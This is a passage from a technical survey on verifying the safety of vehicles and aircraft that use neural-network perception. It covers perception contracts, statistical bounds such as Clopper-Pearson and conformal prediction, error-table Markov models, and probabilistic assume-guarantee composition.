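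M is smaller than the largest safe contract. At x = 1, an estimate of 3.8 is wrong by 2.8 metres but still safe, because it only makes the vehicle steer back harder. For each x, the largest safe set of estimates runs from 2x − 1.8 to 2x + 1.8. Astorga and colleagues point out that for a realistic vehicle, the largest set may be too complex to write in a simple logic. They therefore look for a simpler set inside it that still contains the network's estimates.

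### Leaving room for error

A safe set chosen for perfect perception may leave no room for mistakes. The main system that Astorga and colleagues study is a simulated electric car that drives at about 2.8 metres per second in a lane 4 metres wide. A network called LaneNet detects the lane markings, and further software turns them into estimates of the distance d from the centre and the heading error ψ. The original invariant requires that

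V = √(d² + ψ²)

never increases, with d in metres and ψ in radians. But if the car is slightly left of the centre and the network places it slightly to the right, the controller steers left and V increases. In the lane example without wind, a rule of this kind would allow only estimates between 0 and 4 centimetres for a vehicle 1 centimetre from the centre.

The relaxed rule therefore lets V increase as long as it stays below 1. The car starts with V at no more than 1.23, so it still stays within 1.23 metres of the centre, and the edge of the lane is 2 metres away. Of the 40 regions into which the car's positions and headings were divided, LaneNet's estimates were harmless for every training image in 22 under the original rule and in 30 under the relaxed rule. The other ten include regions where the car is far from the centre and points outwards. There LaneNet often fails, and the controller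 steers the car off the road.

### Learning the sets from images

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) built a forerunner of these contracts in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*. They placed the centre of each set by fitting a function to the network's outputs, then made the set as large as safety allowed. Such a set is safe by construction, but many of the network's estimates may fall outside it.

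Astorga and colleagues instead require the contract to contain every harmless estimate in the training data. Their data pairs true states with LaneNet's estimates for 24,144 simulated images of roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. A solver first labels each pair harmless if the controller's response would preserve the invariant, and harmful otherwise. In each region, a learner then builds a decision tree that accepts all the harmless pairs and rejects all the harmful ones found so far. The solver searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant, and adds it to the data as harmful. These two steps repeat until the solver finds no such pair.

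One of the resulting contracts covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and points slightly towards it. An error is positive if it makes the controller steer less to the right than it should. If the position error in metres and the heading error in radians add up to less than 0.163, the heading error only has to be below 0.132 radians (about 7.6 degrees). Otherwise, the sum must be below 0.415, and the true state and estimated heading must satisfy a further condition. As in the lane example, errors that strengthen the correction matter less. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand.

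For speeds between 2.5 and 3 metres per second, the method found contracts for all 40 regions. It took about five minutes per region where all the training images were harmless and about 15 minutes elsewhere. It also found contracts for all 25 regions of a second system, a robot that drives between rows of crops.

The researchers then recorded 800 new simulated drives of 20 seconds each. The contracts agreed with a direct check of the invariant on 99.89% of the new pairs in regions where all training images were harmless, and on 88.57% in the other regions. These figures measure how well the contracts separate harmless estimates from harmful ones, not how often the car is safe. In the ten difficult regions the network violates its contract, so the safety theorem does not cover a drive that enters them.

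The proof of correctness also has a small gap. The solver approximates trigonometric functions and sometimes returns false counterexamples. When it returned only false counterexamples, the researchers accepted the contract, though they acknowledge that they had not strictly proved it.

### Finding the light in which an aircraft can land

If a network fails in some kinds of light, there may be no contract that meets both conditions for all of them. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) therefore narrow the range of environments while they build the contract.

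The first system is a simulated aircraft with six state variables: three for position, two for direction and one for speed. It approaches a runway from 2.3 kilometres away and must stay inside a sequence of shrinking boxes. A neural network finds key points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric algorithm calculates the aircraft's position and direction from them.

Here M(x) is a ball. Regression on sampled estimates gives its centre. Quantile regression, which fits a curve that a chosen share of the data stays below, gives its radius. The algorithm computes the reachable set with M in place of the network, and there are three possible outcomes:

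- If the reachable set stays inside the boxes, the contract is correct.
- If at some moment it lies completely outside its box, the algorithm reports a counterexample.
- If it lies partly outside, the algorithm splits the set of starting states, removes environments in which the estimates are poor, and learns a new contract.

After 12 rounds of refinement, the algorithm had a correct contract, learned from 40,000 samples. It had removed much of the range of ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15, where 1 is normal. It had also removed some nearly normal light, from 0.95 to 1.1, when the sun was at 14 to 23 degrees to the runway, because glare hid the key points. At the same sun angles, dim light of 0.4 to 0.6 was acceptable because the sun compensated for it. All 30 simulated landings in the accepted conditions met the requirement, while 8 of 10 in the removed conditions violated it.

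The second system is a drone with 12 state variables that flies through a series of gates in varying fog and darkness. After 23 rounds, only a small range around clear, bright conditions remained. All 20 simulated flights inside that range succeeded, and 19 of the 20 flights outside it failed.

In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) extend the method from safety to stability. Their contracts must ensure that a Lyapunov function decreases until the aircraft is within 3.6 metres of its planned path. They found acceptable conditions for both rendered scenes and Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow.

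### Conformity is tested, not proved

The central objection to perception contracts is that all these studies check conformity only on samples. In the 2023 flight studies, 92.4% of the sampled estimates for landing and 72.4% of those for the drone fell inside their contracts, but the theorem requires all of them to. During the 30 test landings the share rose to 98.6%, which still left 410 of about 30,000 estimates outside the contract, an average of 14 per landing. The theorem therefore can't explain why those landings were safe. They were more likely safe because one bad estimate seldom does much harm before better ones follow. Enlarging M would raise conformity, but M is no longer correct once it is too large.

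Hsieh and colleagues do not prove that the perception component satisfies its contract. They write that they "will not attempt to solve this problem formally" and offer statistical evidence instead. Astorga and colleagues consider such a proof impossible. They see the contract as a precise requirement that testers can check on single images, and testing more images increases confidence in the system.

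They also argue that the contract is a stricter test than watching whether the vehicle stays safe. In one image, LaneNet detected only two of the road's three lanes, so the car held its course when it should have steered right. This did not violate the invariant at low speed, but it would have at higher speeds. The contract covers all the speeds in the model, so it rejects the estimate even when the car is driving slowly. The test requires the true state, so it works only where extra sensors can measure that state.

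In Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Sayan Mitra, whose team carried out these studies, says that whether a given network meets the bounds is a matter for "a statistical guarantee". The article also reports that the team has proved the safety of lane tracking and automatic landing, which can suggest a stronger result. The statistical guarantee applies only while the images in operation come from the same distribution as the samples, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge for their landing study. Statistical methods can also give each region of states its own error bound, as in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025).

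### From the estimate back to the true state

Without its true state, a vehicle in operation can't look up M(x), but it can use the preimage of the contract:

M⁻¹(x̂) = all states x for which x̂ lies in M(x)

If the network conforms to M, the preimage contains the true state. For the lane contract and an estimate of 0.5, the preimage runs from −0.65 to 1, which is too wide to be very useful. If the network is known to err by at most 0.3 metres, the preimage runs only from 0.2 to 0.8. A useful preimage therefore needs a contract that closely describes the network's errors, rather than the loosest one that safety allows.

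Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learned the inverse map directly. They worked with a real quadcopter that uses a camera to find its landing pad. They trained a small network on 5,000 measurements to turn each estimate of the pad's position into an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. The quadcopter lands only if the ellipsoid fits in a 10 by 10 by 5 centimetre box. Otherwise it flies to a new point and measures again. It landed safely in all ten trials, compared with one in ten when it acted on every estimate.

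The ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19% of test measurements. When the researchers increased the camera image delay beyond its level in training, the miss rate rose to 11.05%. The inverse contract had modeled the errors of one camera setting, and its output did not show that the setting had changed.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses the preimage to correct estimates while a car drives. A second network, trained on about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates, proposes a set of states that could have produced the current estimate. Among the proposed states that lie in the safe set, the method picks the riskiest, for example the one with the shortest gap to the car in front. The controller then acts as if the car were in that state.

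The tests used 54 simulated cruise-control scenarios that combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 safely. With the perception networks alone, it completed only nine safely, all in clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. In the 12 that remained unsafe, the researchers found that the true state had fallen outside the computed preimage, so their theorem did not apply. On test data, the preimage contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

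The theorem also assumes that a command that is safe in one state is safe in every less risky state. This is reasonable for following distance, since braking hard enough for a short gap is hard enough for a longer one, but it can fail for steering. Miao and colleagues give distance from the lane centre as an example of a risk measure. With that measure and the wide preimage above, the correction changes an estimate of 0.5 to 1, and the controller moves the vehicle 0.5 metres to the right. If the vehicle is really at −0.65, it ends up at −1.15, outside the lane. Without the correction, it would have moved to −0.9, and the wind could not have pushed it out. With the narrower preimage, from 0.2 to 0.8, the correction is harmless.

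### Modelling the camera instead

Unlike a real camera, a simulated scene comes with a formula for its images, so a tool can bound the images themselves.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) bounds the images a controller could receive over a range of states, such as arm angles from 45 to 50 degrees. The method splits the image into objects and describes how each one moves or rotates as the state changes. It computes lower and upper bounds for every pixel of each object, then combines them into bounds for the whole image. A neural network verifier uses these to bound the controller's command, and the physical model then gives a set that contains every possible next state. The paper applies the method to three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a two-link arm.

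This proof uses no samples, and it needs no perception contract because it traces the effect of the images through to the command. The largest images had 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers, about a seventh of TaxiNet's input. Bounding such an image took 4 to 26 seconds per time step, depending on the task. The bounds on the state grew looser with every step and tended to be looser for larger images.

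Gaussian splats allow more realistic scenes by representing a scene as many coloured, partly transparent blobs fitted to photographs. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) bounds the colour of every pixel over a continuous range of camera positions and directions. The order of the blobs can change as the camera moves, and a simple bound adds up the colours of all the blobs that could be in front, so the pixel may appear white. The method avoids this by checking, for each pair of blobs, whether one can hide the other. It handles scenes with more than 750,000 blobs and is 2 to 14 times faster than the only earlier method of its kind, which required scenes made of triangles and did not allow the camera to rotate.

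A network can also learn to generate the images, as in the taxiing problems from the verification competition. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) argues that a generator's extra inputs for variation in the surroundings have no physical meaning, so a verifier has to allow a wide range for them and considers far too many images. Its proposed method generates each image from the physical state alone, which gives tighter bounds but leaves out any variation that the state does not determine.

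With all these methods, the unproved assumption now concerns the scene instead of the network. Bounds on a splat scene cover every picture the renderer can produce from the chosen positions, but not the difference between those pictures and photographs of the real place. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits controllers trained in simulation, and that using it for a real system would require a further guarantee linking the simulation to reality.

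## Guarantees estimated from samples

The studies of perception contracts relied on testing to check that a network conforms to its contract. If the tests are independent and come from the conditions in which the system will operate, they can give an upper bound, at a stated confidence, on how often the network's estimates fall outside the contract, but they cannot prove that this never happens.

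### What a run of successful tests shows

Suppose each test draws a random image from those conditions and checks whether the network's estimate satisfies its contract. Let b be the unknown probability of a failure. If b were 1%, the network would pass 1,000 independent tests in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. After 1,000 successes, a failure rate of 1% is therefore hard to believe. For a bound with 99.9% confidence, one looks for the largest b that would still produce such a result with probability 0.001:

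(1 − b)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001, so b = 1 − 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.0069

The network therefore meets its contract at least 99.3% of the time, with 99.9% confidence.

This is the one-sided form of a bound that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, give the general version for k failures in M tests. The bound is the largest b for which

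Σ (M choose j) · bʲ · (1 − b)^(M − j) ≥ β, summing over j = 0, …, k

where 1 − β is the confidence. One failure in 1,000 tests raises the bound from 0.69% to 0.92%.

The 99.3% describes the network, while the 99.9% is the confidence level of the procedure. If many teams tested networks this way, at most about one in a thousand would get a false bound. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, call such a method conservatively valid because its confidence level holds whatever the true failure rate is.

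Testing cannot practically establish very low failure rates. Even with no failures, showing with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is below b takes about 6.9/b tests, which is 6.9 million for a limit of one in a million and 6.9 billion for one in a billion. A camera recording ten images per second would need 22 years to collect 6.9 billion images, and successive images would not be independent. At 95% confidence, the one-in-a-billion limit would still take 3 billion tests. The images must also be new to the network. A developer who retrains a network on the images it failed and then tests it on the same images learns almost nothing about its failure rate.

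A failure rate per image is also different from a failure rate per journey. If a network failed independently on 0.69% of images, it would process 100 images without a failure only about half the time. But the number of failures doesn't determine how safe the journey is, since that depends on what the controller and the aircraft do after a failure.

### An error table in place of the camera and network

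In their closed-loop analysis, Păsăreanu and colleagues replace TaxiNet and its camera with a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true state. The probabilities come from 11,108 labelled images. In 7,035 of these, the aircraft's true heading was in the "straight" band. TaxiNet placed 4,748 of the 7,035 in the correct band, 2,139 in the left band and 148 in the right band, which gives probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021.

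| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 2,101 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

TaxiNet is much better at recognising a left heading than a right one. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain this. A second table covers the cross-track error, divided into five bands. Both tables stay small regardless of how many weights the network has.

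Together with the controller and the aircraft, the tables form a Markov chain, a model in which the current state determines the probability of every next state. The model checker PRISM then calculates the probability that a trace reaches an error. The probability of one such trace can be calculated by hand from the published model. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight. With probability 0.266, the estimates cause an unnecessary right turn, mostly because the network classifies "straight" as "left". The aircraft is now one band to the right and points right. With probability 0.199, the controller holds course instead of correcting this, which takes the aircraft to the outermost band. There the controller holds course again with probability 0.172, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Multiplying the three probabilities gives this trace a probability of 0.0091.

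Almost all of the 0.91% probability of leaving the taxiway within three moves comes from this one path. The probability of exceeding the heading limit in the same time is 1.7%. Over 29 moves, these probabilities rise to about 21% and 25%, so nearly half of all runs end in a violation. These are not accident rates for Boeing's aircraft, because the model's bands are wide and every turn shifts the heading by a whole band. But they show how much the loop adds to single-image errors. They also show that a safety probability means little without its time horizon, since in this model an aircraft that taxis for long enough is certain to violate a requirement.

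Păsăreanu and colleagues treat errors in position and heading as independent to keep the model small, although the same glare could spoil both estimates. They note that a single table for pairs of position and heading would be more precise.

### Intervals instead of single numbers

Each entry in the table is an estimate. The 0.304 entry is based on 7,035 images and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.293 to 0.315. The outermost band on the right has only 629 images. TaxiNet placed 24% of them in the centre, with an interval of about 0.21 to 0.27. The outermost band on the left has only 398 images. The data are thinnest near the edges of the taxiway, where a wrong estimate does the most harm.

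Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to calculate how this uncertainty affects the safety probability. FACT treats the table entries as unknowns, derives a formula for the probability of an error, and uses the image counts to calculate a confidence interval for it. They obtained intervals for three moves at confidence levels from 95% to 99%. A standard large-sample approximation from the same counts gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8% to 1.0% around the 0.91%. FACT could not analyze a longer horizon within two hours, whereas PRISM takes less than a tenth of a second for a horizon about ten times as long when the entries are fixed numbers.

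To get even that limited result, they removed every transition that never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 2,101 images with a left heading was read as "right", so the model gives this error zero probability. By the binomial bound, its true probability could be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. In the one case where FACT could analyse the model both with and without such transitions, the intervals hardly differed, but that case covered only two moves.

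An entry also describes an average over a band, whereas the vehicle is always at one particular place in it. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. In a synthetic version of this example, the probability of detecting the obstacle is 50% at 35 metres and 27% at 45 metres. If a single band covers this range, even a perfect estimate of the average is too optimistic for a car at the far end.

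Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the distances into bands.
2. Calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection probability in each band. For 95% confidence in a table with 20 bands, each interval needs 99.75% confidence, so that the chances of error add up to at most 5%.
3. Fit a smooth curve to all the data, measure how much it changes within each band, and widen the interval by that amount in both directions.

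PRISM then computes the lowest and highest safety probabilities that any values inside the intervals allow.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested this in the driving simulator CARLA with YOLO11, a widely used object detector. They built the tables from 181,000 images, recorded on 500 drives towards the obstacle at a constant 6 metres per second. In 500 separate runs with the braking system on, the car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second and crashed 330 times. The method's range contained the measured safety probability, including its margin of error, for every band width they tried, while a table of single numbers never did. Without step 3, the method worked only for narrow bands.

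The method gives a wide range when the bands are wide. Narrower bands need less widening in step 3, but they leave fewer images in each band, which makes the intervals in step 2 longer. The theorem behind the method also assumes that the fitted curve does not understate the change within a band. Cleaveland and colleagues found this largely true in their tests but did not prove it.

### Bounding the next error

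A binomial test requires a contract to test against. Conformal prediction works in the other direction, turning past errors into a bound that the next error will respect with a chosen probability. Given N past errors in increasing order, z₁ to z_N, and an allowed miss rate α, the bound is

z_k, where k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past errors and α = 5%, k is 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error.

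The proof requires only that the past errors and the new one be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Their distribution can have any shape. Without ties, the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 errors, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise this probability.

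If k is larger than N, the list contains no such error, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound requires N ≥ 1/α − 1. For a miss rate of 5%, 19 past errors are enough, and the bound is then the largest of them.

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected, so the bound from the one set it has may hold less often. With 19 errors in the set, there is a 13.5% chance that the bound covers less than 90% of new errors. Dietrich and colleagues calculated that, allowing a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, it takes 1,047 samples to come within five percentage points of 95% and 72,347 to come within half a point.

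Conformal prediction also gives a different guarantee from the binomial test, and Coppola and Mazo show that three published papers on the safety of control systems confused the two. Suppose each test run is either safe or unsafe. A conformal predictor can then output "safe" or "safe or unsafe", and the second output is always correct but uninformative. In their example, there are only two past runs, and the predictor outputs "safe" unless both were unsafe. If 30% of all runs are unsafe, the prediction "safe" is right only 70% of the time. A theorem nevertheless guarantees that the predictor will reach 80% accuracy with probability at least 4%. The guarantee holds because in 9% of cases both past runs are unsafe and the predictor outputs "safe or unsafe". Someone who saw one safe and one unsafe run would be wrong to take the theorem as evidence that at most 20% of runs are unsafe.

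Direct testing, which counts failures and applies the binomial bound, is the better way to estimate a failure rate. Conformal prediction can be adapted to the task, but Dietrich and colleagues prove that the adapted version always gives a looser bound. With 1,500 samples in their case study, the average bounds were 2.3% for direct testing and 2.8% for conformal prediction. Conformal prediction is useful for finding an error bound that a reachability tool can then treat as the worst case.

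### The cost of a long horizon

A proof about a closed loop requires the error to stay within its bound at every step. The obvious method is to calculate a separate bound for each step and divide the allowed miss rate among the steps. With 100 steps and a total of 5%, each step gets 0.05%. A finite bound then requires at least 1/0.0005 − 1 = 1,999 recorded trajectories. With exactly that many, the bound at each step is the largest error recorded at that step.

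A second method uses the largest error in each trajectory as its score. Each trajectory contributes one number, so 19 trajectories are enough for a finite bound at 5%, however many steps they have. But the same bound applies everywhere. If a network is accurate on straight road and poor at corners, the reachability tool has to allow for errors on the straights as large as those at corners, and the enclosures grow with every step. More recent methods give each time step its own weight, which helps when errors are often large at particular times.

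### Error bounds for each region of states

Perception errors often depend more on where a vehicle is than on how long it has been moving. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the states into regions and gives each region its own bound. A region's score is the largest error in a trajectory while the system is inside that region. The method divides the allowed miss rate among the regions instead of the time steps. If a total miss rate of 5% is split equally among seven regions, finite bounds require only 139 trajectories, even over thousands of steps.

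Their follow-up paper, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, lets the shares differ and allows regions in more than one dimension. A search algorithm chooses the borders and the shares, favouring tight bounds in regions that the system visits often and early, because an error that enters the reachable set early has more time to grow. One set of trajectories determines the regions and a separate set determines the bounds. Otherwise the search could choose borders that happen to make the calibration errors look small, and new errors would no longer be exchangeable with them. The tool Verisig then computes reachable sets that allow for any error within the regional bounds. With probability at least 95%, a trajectory respects all the bounds and therefore stays inside these sets.

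The first test was the mountain car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car must swing back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. One network estimates the car's position from a blurred image, and another controls the engine. The second test was the simulated F1/10 racing car taking a single corner, again with 21 laser readings. Each test used 4,000 trajectories, half of them kept for checking the bounds. The table compares the new method to one that weights time steps. The new method's results are for the number of regions that gave the smallest reachable sets.

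| | Regional bounds | Time-weighted bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car: total width of reachable sets | 4.36 | 5.51 |
| Mountain car: test trajectories within bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Mountain car: verification time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car: total area of reachable sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Racing car: smallest distance to a wall | 21.0 cm | 19.8 cm |
| Racing car: test trajectories within bounds | 97.5% | 94.6% |
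| Racing car: verification time | 213 hours | 196 hours |

For the mountain car, regional bounds made the reachable sets 21% smaller, but verification took five times as long because a reachable set that crosses a border splits into branches that the tool must follow separately. With only two regions, the total width was more than 9, much worse than with the time-weighted method. For the racing car, regional bounds shrank the area of the reachable sets by only half a percent and improved the distance to the wall by about a centimetre. Most of the branching there came from the controller, which always steers as far as possible to one side or the other.

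The racing car's trajectories last only five seconds, and a 95% guarantee for one corner is far below what a passenger would accept, although a trajectory that breaks its bounds doesn't necessarily hit a wall. Tightening the guarantee to 99.9% with nine equal regions would require at least 8,999 calibration trajectories, and the bounds would have to grow to cover much rarer errors.

### Errors that persist from image to image

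The binomial bound assumes independent tests, but consecutive images are rarely independent. Suppose 1,000 images come from ten independent drives, and the light on each drive determines whether the network succeeds on all its images or fails on all of them. If the network succeeds on all 1,000 images, they count as only ten independent successes. At 99.9% confidence, ten successes show that the network fails on at most about 50% of drives, whereas 1,000 independent successes would show that it fails on at most about 0.7% of images.

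The CARLA study has a mild form of this problem. Its 181,000 images come from 500 drives, so each drive contributes about nine images to every five-metre band. The Clopper-Pearson intervals are calculated as if these nine were independent samples, an assumption Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge.

Dependence between failures also affects the model of the loop. Suppose a network fails on 10% of images. If the failures are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.1%. If they all come from the 10% of journeys in bad light, it is 10%. A Markov chain built from the table gives 0.1% in both cases. The chain may therefore greatly underestimate the risk, because one bad estimate often does little harm but several in a row can be fatal.

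One remedy is to let the chance of a detection depend on recent results as well as on distance, because weather and similar positions make successive results alike. Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021) do this in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* for a braking system that reports an obstacle only if at least two of the last three images contained a detection. The dependence between results affects how much such a filter helps. If misses are independent and occur at a rate of 10%, the filter lowers the rate to 2.8%, but if each miss persists for the whole journey, the rate stays at 10%. The drawback of modelling the dependence is that it requires a larger table, with fewer images for each entry.

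The other remedy is to count each whole trajectory as one sample, as the regional bounds do. Errors within a trajectory may then depend on one another in any way, provided that the trajectories are independent. However, this gives far fewer samples than counting each image separately.

### The loop chooses its own inputs

A controller determines which states the vehicle visits, and therefore which images the network receives, so both papers on regional bounds require the calibration trajectories to come from the same controller that will later drive the vehicle. If engineers use the bounds to improve the controller, they need new trajectories, because the new version will take the vehicle to different states. Waite and colleagues leave calibration with a different controller to future work.

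Error tables are less sensitive to a change of controller, because each row applies to only one vehicle state. If a new controller sends the aircraft to the edge of the taxiway more often, the model uses the outer rows more often, but their values can stay the same. This holds only if the state includes everything that affects the errors. The CARLA tables depend on distance alone and come from drives at 6 metres per second, while the braking tests started at 20 metres per second. On a real car, images might be more blurred at the higher speed, and the row for "40 metres away" would then mix two error rates.

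The 95% guarantee for the mountain car is also an average over its starting positions, which were chosen at random between −0.55 and −0.45. All the failures could come from a strip 0.005 wide, and a car that always started there could fail every time without contradicting the theorem. An ordinary reachability proof covers every starting state separately.

### When conditions change after calibration

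All of these methods assume that conditions in operation resemble those in the sample. The mountain-car experiment tests this assumption only in part. Its calibration and test images had the same blur, which was absent from the network's training images. The experiment therefore shows that calibration can account for a change that occurs before it, but does not test the effect of a later change.

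TaxiNet's accuracy on headings is 91% for bright images and 54% for dark ones. A table made from equal numbers of both would give 73%, which understates accuracy by day and overstates it at dusk. Separate tables for day and dusk would be more accurate, if the system can tell which one applies.

Robust versions of the statistical methods allow for a limited shift. One way to measure a shift is by the largest change it makes to the probability of any event. If that change is at most 3 percentage points, a bound that holds for new errors 98% of the time in calibration conditions still holds at least 95% of the time after the shift. To guarantee 95% after such a shift, one therefore calibrates for 98%, which raises the minimum number of samples from 19 to 49 and makes the bound larger.

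Another way is to limit how much more frequent any condition can become. If no kind of image is more than five times as common in operation as it was in testing, the failure rate can rise at most fivefold, so 1,000 successful tests still show a rate below 3.5%. If engineers know how the frequencies will change, they can weight the samples accordingly instead of assuming the worst case.

The team has to justify the 3 points or the factor of five with other evidence, because the calibration data contain no information about later conditions. Even with the correction, the guarantee is limited when calibration omits some operating conditions. Suppose a team calibrates only on bright images, and 10% of the images in operation are dark. The shift is then 10 percentage points, and even a bound that never failed in bright light would have a guarantee of only 90%. Collecting more bright images would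 not improve this. The team would have to collect dark images or keep the aircraft from relying on the network in the dark.

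## Combining guarantees that hold only with some probability

Suppose engineers test a component whose contract assumes A and guarantees G. In 1,000 tests, A holds only ten times, and the component violates G all ten times. The other 990 tests satisfy the contract because A is false, so the component passes 99% of its tests. If the engineers connect it to a part that always makes A true, the system fails every time.

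### An implication and a conditional probability

The 99% is the probability of the implication "if A, then G". The probability of G given A, written P(G | A), is 0 in this example. This formula relates the two:

P(A ⇒ G) = 1 − P(A) · (1 − P(G | A))

If the implication from A to G held in 99% of the tests, how often G held when A did depends on how often A held. If A held in half of the tests, G held in 98% of that half. If A held in only a tenth of the tests, G held in 90% of that tenth.

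A proof about the joined system can use either the probability that the implication "if A, then G" fails or the probability that G fails given A, provided that the probability is taken over the joined system's own traces. Suppose that the assumption A fails on those traces with probability at most α. If the implication fails with probability at most β, then the guarantee G holds with probability at least 1 − α − β, because G can fail only if A or the implication fails. If instead G fails with probability at most γ given A, then G holds with probability at least (1 − α)(1 − γ).

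The component above breaks this condition because connecting it changes how often A holds, which lowers the probability of the implication from 0.99 to 0. The conditional probability does not depend on how often A holds, so it carries over more easily, but it can still change if different cases of A become common. For example, suppose a distance sensor's contract assumes at most 5 millimetres of rain per hour. The sensor may be accurate in 99% of tests within that limit, most of them in drizzle, and do much worse on a route where the rain is usually close to the limit. A proof that covers every input in a region avoids both problems because it does not depend on how often each input occurs.

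### Adding up the failures

If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂ on the same traces, both hold together with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1

This is the union bound. In the worst case the two failures never coincide, so their probabilities add. With p₁ = p₂ = 0.95, the bound is 0.90. Multiplying the two gives 0.9025, which is correct only if the failures are independent. If fog causes both failures, they coincide and the true probability may be as high as 0.95.

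For a chain of three components, suppose that on a given share of journeys:

- a distance sensor stays within its error bound (99.3%),
- a controller sends every command on time (99.9%),
- the brakes always deliver the promised deceleration (99.5%).

The failure rates add up to 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.3%, so all three contracts hold on at least 98.7% of journeys. The three rates must be measured in the same unit, so a sensor failure rate per image can't be added to a brake failure rate per journey.

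If each figure comes from tests with 99.9% confidence, and the sets of tests are independent, all three bounds are correct with confidence 0.999³, or about 99.7%. Without independence, the union bound gives 1 − 3 · 0.001, which is also 99.7%, so assuming independence gains almost nothing at such high confidence levels.

Under this bound, each component must be more reliable as the system grows. If ten components must together succeed on 99.9% of journeys and the permitted failures are divided equally, each component may fail on at most 0.01% of journeys. Showing this with 99.9% confidence takes about 69,000 journeys without a failure for each component.

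### Small failure rates over long times

The same arithmetic applies to time. If a component fails with probability at most ε at each step, whatever has happened before, the probability of at least one failure in k steps is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

If ε is only the overall failure rate at each step, and earlier events can make a failure more likely, the safe bound is the slightly larger kε.

Suppose a camera takes ten images per second and the network violates its contract on one image in a million, independently of the others. The probability of at least one violation is 3.5% in one hour of driving and 58% in 24 hours. To keep the hourly probability below one in a billion, the network could violate its contract on at most about one image in 36 trillion, and no test could establish a rate that low.

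These figures bound the probability of a contract violation, not of an accident. An inductive invariant avoids the growth because the system has zero probability of leaving it at any step.

### Contracts with probabilities inside them

A stochastic contract places probabilities inside the assumption and the guarantee, as in "if A holds with probability at least 0.8, then G holds with probability at least 0.7". In 2013 Marta Kwiatkowska and colleagues published assume-guarantee rules for such statements. Their components are probabilistic automata, transition systems in which an action can lead to several states, each with a known probability. When several actions are possible, a strategy selects among them and can depend on the whole history.

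An assume-guarantee triple is true of such a component if every strategy that satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the guarantee. If a component fails whenever A holds, the model checker detects this even if A is rare in the test distribution, because it also considers strategies that always make A true.

Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata*, illustrate the basic rule with a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver:

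- Sender: a collision occurs with probability below 0.1.
- Channel: if the probability of a collision is below 0.1, the message goes out with probability at least 0.8.
- Receiver: if the message goes out with probability at least 0.8, it arrives with probability at least 0.7.

Applying the rule to the sender and channel gives 0.8 for the broadcast, and applying it again with the receiver gives 0.7 for arrival, without a model of all three components together. The channel would meet its contract if, for instance, it transmitted eight ninths of the messages that do not collide, since 0.9 · 8/9 = 0.8. The receiver would meet its contract if it picked up seven eighths of the broadcasts. Adding the three failure rates of 1/10, 1/9 and 1/8 would guarantee arrival for only 66.4% of messages, because the union bound does not account for the fact that a message can be lost only once.

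For safety properties, the rule requires the model checker to test the second component against strategies that may stop at any point, because in the joined system the other component may block a shared action and leave the second waiting.

There is also a circular rule, in which M₁ guarantees A₂ if A₁ holds and M₂ guarantees G if A₂ holds. To break the circle, M₂ must also satisfy A₁ without any assumption. The rule therefore does not help with a perception network that guarantees nothing unless the vehicle is already on course.

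### When the probabilities are uncertain

Kwiatkowska and colleagues' rules require exact probabilities, but error rates measured on a network are only estimates. The 2025 paper replaces the exact probabilities with formulas that contain parameters, such as the unknown probability p of a misreading. If each premise holds for a range of parameter values, the conclusion holds wherever the ranges overlap.

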